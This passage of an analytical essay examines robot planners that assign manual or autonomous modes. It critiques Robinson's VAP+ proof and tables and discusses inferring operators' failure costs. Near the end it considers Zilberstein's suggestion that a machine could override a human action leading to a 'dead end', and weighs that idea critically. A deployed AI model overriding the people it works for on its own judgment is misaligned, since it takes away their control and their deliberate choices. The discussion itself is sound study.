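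Paying operators gives them an objective that the analyst partly knows, so the analyst can infer their beliefs from their choices, as in the tennis study, and compare these with the beliefs they state. But payment also partly replaces the objective the experimenter hoped to discover, so a comparison group should work under operators' normal job incentives. The stakes on each pick should also be small, since people may avoid a risky mode only because they dislike gambling with large sums.

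The experimenter should assign the starting mode at random. If operators choose it themselves, those who prefer manual work will more often start there, and the analyst can't separate this preference from a reluctance to switch. For example, in single-subtask jobs, an operator might accept up to 50 extra seconds to stay in manual mode when starting there, but only up to 30 to take over when starting in autonomous mode. The 20-second gap is the combined cost of switching in the two directions. If making the automation take 10 seconds longer to engage widens the gap by 10 seconds, the operator is treating engagement time like any other time. Any gap that remains when switching is instant is probably due to habit or the effort of reconsidering.

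**A search for each person's indifference point.** Most menus reveal little, because one mode is clearly better for that operator. The experimenter can do better by adjusting the extra time after each choice, raising it if the operator chose manual and lowering it otherwise. Starting from a range of 0 to 640 seconds and halving it each time, six consistent choices narrow the range to 10 seconds. With a 10-point difference in failure rates, that still leaves an uncertainty of 100 seconds in the failure price. A 40-point difference reduces it to 25, so the large differences are more informative. (Some offers should follow a fixed schedule, so that operators can't gain by choosing with the next offer in mind.)

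Real choices are noisy, so a statistical search would work better than simple halving. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) describe a method that keeps a distribution of possible rewards instead of one best estimate. They can use that distribution to choose the situation for the next demonstration that should reduce the uncertainty most. They tested the method on grid puzzles, video games and simulated driving, but an experimenter could choose the next menu for an operator in the same way.

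Indifference points at several failure rates also separate a fear of failure from a liking for manual work:

longest acceptable extra time = liking for manual work + failure price × reduction in probability of failure

Suppose an operator will accept up to 10 extra seconds to use manual mode when both modes are equally reliable, and up to 50 when manual mode lowers the failure rate by 20 percentage points. The additional 40 seconds imply that avoiding one failure is worth 200 seconds to the operator. An analyst who used only the second choice and ignored the preference for manual mode would estimate 250. The first 10 seconds could reflect a desire for control, enjoyment or a wish to stay in practice. They could also arise because handing control back is harder than taking it. Randomising the starting mode can't rule this out, because it reveals only the combined effort of switching in both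 directions.

The formula is a straight line, so a third failure rate can test it. If the formula is right, this operator should accept up to 90 extra seconds to lower the failure rate by 40 points. If the limit jumps once the machine fails more than one time in ten, the operator is probably following a fixed rule. If it rises steeply for small risks and then flattens, the operator may be giving small probabilities too much weight. The experimenter should also repeat some menus to measure the noise, and include a few in which one mode is both quicker and safer to catch people who aren't paying attention.

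Finally, the analyst should predict each person's choices under conditions they have never faced, such as a longer reset or a more reliable machine. Predicting more choices under familiar conditions would be too easy a test, since the imitation model that outperformed Kim and colleagues' method did so without inferring an objective. The predictions should also beat simple alternatives, such as assuming that the operator stays in the same mode. Economists have met this demanding standard. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which a model fitted only to the control group accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change.

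Successful predictions would be good evidence that the objective captures something stable about the operator. They still couldn't determine how the penalty for switching divides between taking over and handing back, or rule out that the operator wants to drop things but is very bad at choosing how to do so, because these alternatives can predict the same choices from every menu.

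## What happens when the inferred objective is built into a planner?

A planner that assigns modes needs a rule for choosing between them. It can record what operators do in each situation and copy them, or it can infer a cost function from their choices and minimise it, as the mobile robot did when it learned from an operator's steering how long a detour to accept. The designer can also write down a cost function without knowing what operators are optimising.

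These planners might all pick the same modes until something changes. If a new joystick makes manual control 20 seconds faster, a planner that copies operators needs data from people using it before it can adjust. The planners that use inferred weights or the designer's weights can include the new time in their formulas immediately, but the inferred weights may be wrong, and the designer's weights may be very different from the operator's.

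Robinson's planner, VAP+, minimises a cost defined by its designer, who decides what counts as a cost (time, in both of Robinson's tests) and how much a failure adds. Operators contribute only their speeds and success rates, which measure how well they work rather than what they want. The first picking experiment did influence the design, because Robinson took it to show that operators' choices were Pareto optimal and built a planner to look for similar solutions. But VAP+ uses no weights estimated from those choices. Robinson says that it can select the autonomy level "in the same way as the human", but he also lists as an advantage that it avoids "the need to determine a human cost function", which describes it more accurately.

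### How VAP+ chooses a plan

For each subtask, VAP+ calculates the expected cost of everything from that point to the end of the job:

expected cost = time for this subtask + chance of success × expected cost from the next subtask + chance of failure × F

F is the penalty for failure, in seconds. The designer sets it, for example to the time needed to reset the system. Finishing the last subtask leaves no further time or penalty to count, so the planner can start there and work backwards (backward induction).

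The original VAP needed the subtasks to come in a fixed order, but VAP+ can also handle jobs that people do in different orders. In the later picking test, for example, some operators turned the gripper before lowering it, and others lowered it first. The planner can compare different orders as well as different modes.

To choose the modes, VAP+ starts with every subtask manual. It works out how much the expected cost of the whole job would change if the machine took over each subtask, hands over the one that lowers the cost most, and repeats. Each handover creates a new autonomy level, and the planner uses the cheapest one. (In other passages the dissertation starts from full autonomy and hands subtasks to the operator, but the idea is the same.)

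The last two subtasks of the later picking test show how much depends on F. In clutter, on the operators' third trial, Robinson measured these averages:

| Subtask | Manual | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Set the height of the gripper | 4.7 s, succeeds 90% of the time | 2.5 s, succeeds 60% of the time |
| Grasp and lift the object | 4.5 s, succeeds 70% of the time | 2.9 s, succeeds 70% of the time |

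The machine grasps as reliably as the operator and does it faster, so it should do the grasp whatever F is. The expected cost from the grasp onwards is then 2.9 + 0.3F. Going back one step, the expected costs of the two ways to set the height are:

autonomous height: 2.5 + 0.6 × (2.9 + 0.3F) + 0.4F = 4.24 + 0.58F

manual height: 4.7 + 0.9 × (2.9 + 0.3F) + 0.1F = 7.31 + 0.37F

Setting the height manually adds 3.07 seconds and lowers the chance of failure by 21 percentage points, so it is better only if F is more than 3.07 / 0.21 = 14.6 seconds. Considering the height alone would give 2.2 / 0.3 = 7.3 seconds, which is half the right answer because it ignores the time and risk of the grasp.

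The machine should set the height if a failure only means spending a few seconds putting the object back, but the operator should set it if a failure might break something. In the original picking experiment, operators' favourite setting in clutter implied that they considered a failure at least as bad as losing 58 seconds. If that carried over to the new robot, it would be enough to decide this case, but not one where manual control was much slower. If setting the height by hand took a minute longer than leaving it to the machine, manual control would be better only if operators considered a failure worse than losing 290 seconds. The experiment didn't show whether they did, because their choices gave only a lower limit.

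The designer also has to decide what F includes. If the robot must keep trying until it succeeds, F has to cover the next attempt as well as the reset. At the 14.6-second threshold, restarting these two subtasks has an expected cost of 12.7 seconds, which leaves 1.9 seconds for the reset. The operator should therefore set the height if a reset takes two seconds or more. If the robot gives up after a failure, F doesn't include another attempt. Failure then has a lower cost in the formula than success whenever F is smaller than the expected cost of carrying on, because a failed job skips the remaining subtasks. Robinson's account of the picking test doesn't give the value of F he used.

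### Where the proof goes wrong

Robinson offers a proof that the costs of successive levels form a convex curve, so each handover saves less than the one before, until further handovers add to the cost. The proof assumes that handing over a subtask changes its cost but not the probability of reaching the next one. Under that assumption, each saving is independent of the others, and the planner only has to take them in order, largest first.

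But the modes succeed at different rates (60% and 90% in the table). A handover that changes the success rate also changes how often the later subtasks happen, and so how much handing those over saves.

The curve can fail to be convex with only two subtasks. Suppose F is 100 seconds. The operator takes 20 seconds to find the object and succeeds half the time, while the machine takes 10 seconds and always succeeds. The grasp never fails, and takes the operator 60 seconds and the machine 20. The fully manual plan has an expected cost of 100 seconds. Handing over the search lowers it to 70, and then handing over the grasp lowers it to 30. The second handover saves 40 seconds and the first only 30, because after the first handover the grasp happens every time instead of half the time, which doubles the expected saving from doing it faster.

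The planner still finds the best plan in that example. With three subtasks it can choose the wrong one, because it never gives a subtask back to the operator. Suppose F is again 100 seconds. The operator does the first subtask in 48 seconds and never fails, while the machine takes 10 seconds and succeeds 20% of the time. Each of the other two subtasks takes 40 seconds by hand and 20 by machine, and never fails either way.

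| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| All manual | 128 s |
| Machine does the first subtask only | 106 s |
| Machine does the second or third subtask only | 108 s |
| Machine does the first and one other | 102 s |
| Machine does all three | 98 s |
| Machine does the second and third | 88 s |

VAP+ hands over the first subtask because that gives the largest immediate saving, then continues to full autonomy at 98 seconds, missing the best plan, which takes 88. At the beginning, success on the first subtask leads to 80 seconds of manual work, so failure is only slightly worse. Once the machine does the later subtasks, success leads to only 40 more seconds. The operator's reliability on the first subtask is then worth the extra time, but the planner has already handed that subtask over.

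Robinson adopted the one-at-a-time search because comparing all 2^K plans would take too long. When subtasks are done in sequence, backward induction finds the optimal plan without this search. It picks the better mode for the last subtask, then for the one before it, and so on, making one comparison per subtask. If switching modes takes time, the method still works as long as it tracks the current mode, as Kirlik's model did. The predicted costs in Robinson's tests form convex curves, apart from rounding, so the error in the proof may not have affected his plans.

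### The disinfection test

Robinson first tested VAP+ on ARNA, a wheeled robot with an arm, designed to assist nurses. The robot had to drive up to a door handle, line up with the door, and move a tool around the handle as if to spray it or shine ultraviolet light on it. He divided the job into seven subtasks and measured how 15 operators did each one by hand and how the robot did it by itself. VAP+ then calculated the plans, and the operators carried them out.

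The best plan took 42.2 seconds, 51% less than the 85.9 seconds for fully manual operation. Full autonomy took 50.7 seconds, which was already 41% less than manual. The benefit of choosing modes carefully is therefore better measured against full autonomy, and the best plan took 17% less time than that.

These costs can't be completion times. In the best plan, the operator lines up the robot, corrects its position relative to the handle and marks out the area to be treated, and those three subtasks alone averaged 131 seconds by hand. An expected cost can be much lower if many runs fail early and F is small, which is the perverse effect described above. So the 51% is a reduction in the planner's score, and we can't tell how much time an operator would save on a completed job. The test also didn't measure whether the handle was clean afterwards, so a plan that moved the tool quickly but missed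 some of the surface wouldn't have been penalised.

VAP+ did adapt to individuals. For one operator who performed poorly, with a fully manual cost of 120.1 seconds, the planner produced a different plan with a cost of 48.3 seconds. Most of this improvement again came from using the machine, since full autonomy was only 2.4 seconds worse than this plan.

### Did the planner match people's choices?

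The later picking test was supposed to show that VAP+ chooses as people do. Robinson had 25 people each complete three trials, with objects either lying apart or in clutter. He divided the job into five subtasks, which gave six levels. The participants didn't choose the modes in this test. He compared the planner's best levels with the settings people had favoured in the original experiment (setting 3 for objects lying apart and setting 5 in clutter).

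He reports that the planner chose the same numbers, except that it chose level 4 for objects lying apart on the first trial. His tables don't agree:

| Scene | Trial | Best level according to the text | Lowest predicted cost in the tables | Lowest measured cost in the tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying apart | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Lying apart | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Lying apart | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Clutter | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
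| Clutter | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Clutter | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The dissertation numbers levels in different directions in different places, so someone may have reversed the scale, but neither direction reproduces all the reported results. Reversing the six-level scale would turn level 2 into level 5 and correct the results for clutter. But it would also change the predictions for separated objects from 4, 3, 3 to 3, 4, 4, which the text contradicts.

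Even a perfect match would have meant little, because the numbers refer to different plans. At setting 3 in the original experiment, the operator set only the gripper's angle. In the later test, a level's number depended on how many of five different subtasks the planner had switched, and the dissertation doesn't list which subtasks were manual at each level. A better test would be to have the same people choose modes for the new robot, then compare their plans with the planner's, subtask by subtask.

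The planner did better at saving time. The level it predicted would be fastest was actually fastest in only one of the six cases, but it was never more than one level away, and using it would have added at most 1.5 seconds. Robinson also reports average prediction errors below 10%. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in these averages, so the average error for the second cluttered trial is 1.8% even though individual errors were as large as 14%.

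The success rates are also biased against operators. Robinson recorded an error whenever an operator retried a subtask, but the machine never retried, so it couldn't make this kind of error. When a run failed completely, he counted an error against every subtask done up to that point. An operator who positioned the gripper perfectly therefore received an error if the machine then dropped the object.

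### Other planners with a designer's cost

In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, a job that the human does by remote control costs 1 and a failure, which the human has to sort out, usually costs 5. The system assumes that the human never fails, so the robot should work alone whenever its chance of failure is below one in five. (In practice the system also gives the benefit of the doubt to controllers it knows little about, so that it can learn how good they are.)

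In a simulation of a robot arm pushing blocks, the system gave the human more jobs as the penalty for failure rose. With the same human and the same job each time, it gave the human 281 of 1,200 jobs at a penalty of 3, 332 at 5 and 421 at 7.

The team also tested the system on a real robot that had to drive through a partly closed door. Over 400 runs, it asked the human to drive 142 times, for a total cost of 442. A simpler scheme with the same number of human runs, all at the start, had a total cost of 517. The difference corresponds to about 60 failures instead of 75. The team ran each scheme only once, so luck may explain part of the difference. In a simulated navigation task, the best version of the simpler scheme did slightly better than the new system.

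Vats, Kroemer and Likhachev, in *Synergistic Scheduling of Learning and Allocation of Tasks in Human-Robot Teams*, add the option of teaching. Their planner, Act, Delegate or Learn, is given the sequence of jobs in advance and chooses whether the robot should try each job, a person should do it, or the person should teach the robot while doing it. A "domain expert" sets the costs. In a test where a robot pressed Lego parts onto a base, an attempt by the robot cost 10, a job done by the person cost 100, a failure cost another 100, and a lesson cost 200.

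With these costs, the robot should try any job that it has more than a 10% chance of completing, because a failure costs no more than asking the person to do the job. A lesson costs 100 more than letting the person do the job and saves up to 90 on each similar job later, so it is worthwhile if at least two similar jobs remain. On ten sets of ten Lego jobs, the planner had a lower total cost than alternatives that didn't look ahead or couldn't use all the options. If someone who hated clearing up after a robot set the cost of a failure at 300, the robot should try only jobs that it has more than a 70% chance of completing.

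*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called COIL, a planner that can ask people about some of their preferences, such as which bin an object should go in or whether to hold a mug by the handle. The designer still decides how much effort to assign to answering, teaching and doing the job. In a simulation with 15 objects, COIL left two or three of them to the person when a lesson had an effort value of 50 or 100, and 13 when the value was 200.

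COIL also worked on a real conveyor belt. Over four runs of 20 objects, its average cost was 870, compared with 1,075 for a version of the older planner that could also ask about preferences. In a fifth run, the robot failed to learn how to pick up a white mug, so COIL stopped asking for lessons and gave the person 19 of the 20 objects. The older planner did worse when lessons failed, because it kept asking the person to teach it the mug.

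These planners would benefit from inferred weights for failure and effort, since their plans are so sensitive to both. But so far, planners that learn from operators' behaviour, such as the 2026 drone planner, mostly predict what operators will do rather than estimate how much time they would give up to avoid a failure.

### Copying operators' mistakes

Suppose an operator would spend 150 seconds to avoid a failure, but thinks manual mode prevents twice as many failures as it does. An analyst who uses the true rates will infer that the operator would spend 300 seconds to avoid a failure. If manual mode really lowers the risk of failure by 10 percentage points, a planner that uses this figure will accept up to 30 extra seconds of manual work, just as the operator does. An operator who knew the true rates would accept only 15.

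In these conditions, a planner that copies the operator makes the same choices. Inferring a penalty has preserved the mistake and made it harder to notice, because it now looks like a strong dislike of failure. If the designer later adds a display of the true failure rates, the operator may change their behaviour, but the planner will keep using the 300-second penalty until someone estimates it again.

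An analyst who had asked the operator about the risks could give the planner the correct failure penalty of 150 seconds. The planner would then disagree with the operator whenever manual mode took between 15 and 30 seconds longer. Its choices would serve the operator's goals better but match the operator's past choices less often, so agreement with operators is a poor measure of how well a planner helps them.

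A person's mistaken beliefs can also affect a planner that doesn't infer any cost. The competence-aware system in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* learns from people's approvals and overrides. If a person wrongly believes that the robot can't open a certain door and always refuses permission, the system will learn to ask for help there. The paper therefore treats competence as a property of the human and the robot together.

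The same system can mistake a person's correct, consistent answers for random ones. The paper gives the example of a robot that can push doors open but not pull them, and can't tell push doors from pull doors. If a person approves only the push doors, the answers will seem random to the robot, and it may learn to ask for help with every door.

### What the planner stops learning

Once a planner chooses the modes, operators no longer show what they would have chosen, and they no longer practise the subtasks that the planner gives to the machine. In the cluttered picking example, the planner always lets the machine grasp, because the operator is slower and no more reliable. If the operator's success rate at grasping rose from 70% to 90%, manual grasping would be the better choice whenever F was above 8 seconds. The planner could not detect that improvement, because it never lets the operator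 grasp.

The proof that the competence-aware system settles on the right level assumes that it keeps getting feedback about every situation. In a simulation where a robot repeated a single delivery, the robot soon stopped visiting most of the campus. After 150 deliveries, the system was using the right level in almost every situation it still met, but in only about 90% of all situations. With random deliveries, it took about 450 to get close to 100% of all situations.

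A planner can avoid this problem by occasionally using a mode that it estimates to be worse, but someone has to deal with the consequences when the experiment fails. The competence-aware system limits this risk by asking for permission before it tries a level it isn't yet allowed to use. The system that minimises human effort uses its last 50 runs to evaluate a robot controller that is still learning. If it hasn't used that controller for a while, its estimate becomes less certain. It rates uncertain controllers more favourably, so it becomes more likely to try that one again. It does nothing similar for human skills because it assumes that the human always succeeds.

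Those skills can change quickly. On their second trial in clutter, Robinson's participants took 6.2 seconds to set the gripper's height and succeeded 70% of the time. On the third, they took 4.7 seconds and succeeded 90% of the time. This improvement lowers the value of F above which manual height-setting is worthwhile from about 51 seconds to 14.6 seconds. (At that stage the operator should also do the grasp if F is more than 12 seconds.) Some of this change may be noise, since the published success rates are rounded to the nearest 10% and success at manual grasping fell between the two trials. The pilot tests suggest that such changes become rare after the third trial.

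Practice is only one reason performance changes. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, points out that people also get tired, make mistakes, respond late and need time to switch between activities. He cites evidence that drivers who haven't looked across a curve five to eight seconds before they reach it don't slow down enough. A planner could easily overlook such effects. In the disinfection test, Robinson measured the operators' performance while they did the whole job by hand. An operator who has been watching the machine for a minute and suddenly has to take over one subtask may be slower and less reliable than in that test.

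### Whose cost, and who can overrule it?

Suppose a warehouse loses 12 seconds whenever a pick fails, but the operator gets the blame and would spend 60 seconds to avoid a failure. In the cluttered picking example, where the threshold was 14.6 seconds, a planner that uses 12 seconds lets the machine set the height, while one that uses 60 leaves it to the operator. The first planner exposes the operator to more blame and takes away the means of preventing it, and the second uses the warehouse's time to protect the operator. It might be better to stop blaming operators for the machine's mistakes, which could bring the two figures much closer.

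Inferring the objective doesn't settle this conflict, because operators' choices already reflect how their employer treats them. A planner that learned how heavily to weigh failure in a workplace with harsh penalties would be too cautious in one without them. Operators who know their choices will train the planner may also choose strategically, for instance by handing over a tiring subtask more often than they otherwise would.

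A designer's cost can also neglect the operator's interests in a different way. Vats and colleagues suggest that in a factory, the cost of a human's work could depend on the worker's efficiency. That cost would represent the factory's interests fairly well, but not those of an efficient worker who finds the job exhausting, or of one who would give up a little to stay in control.

Letting operators overrule the planner would protect some of these interests. Robinson considered using VAP+ to list the levels and letting the operator choose among them. He rejected this design because it would not use the planner's ability to find the best level itself. But it would have let operators act on information the planner lacked, such as whether a floor was wet or a box was damaged, and it would have continued to record their choices.

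In the competence-aware system, the human always has the final say, but Zilberstein suggests that the machine could override a human action that leads to a dead end. A dead end is a situation where the machine can't finish the job even with human help, such as a Mars rover with a flat battery that it can't recharge. An override seems reasonable to prevent a flat battery, but the machine's model has to be right about what counts as a dead end. The machine might mistake a person's deliberate choice to abandon a job for something more important for an error.

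Overrides are also hard to interpret. If a planner increased the weight it gives to failure after every override, it would be treating each one as a sign that the operator feared failure, when some operators distrust the machine or simply want to do the subtask themselves. A lack of overrides doesn't show that people agree with the planner either, since the Claude Code testers approved a dangerous command. Recording what the operator could see at the time and sometimes asking for a reason would help.

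Where two plans score almost the same, the planner could let the operator choose. In the disinfection test, the best two plans differed only in who corrected the robot's position relative to the handle, and they scored 42.2 and 42.3 seconds. Leaving that choice to operators would have added at most 0.1 seconds by the planner's own measure. An operator who consistently preferred one plan would also have revealed something that the planner's objective left out.
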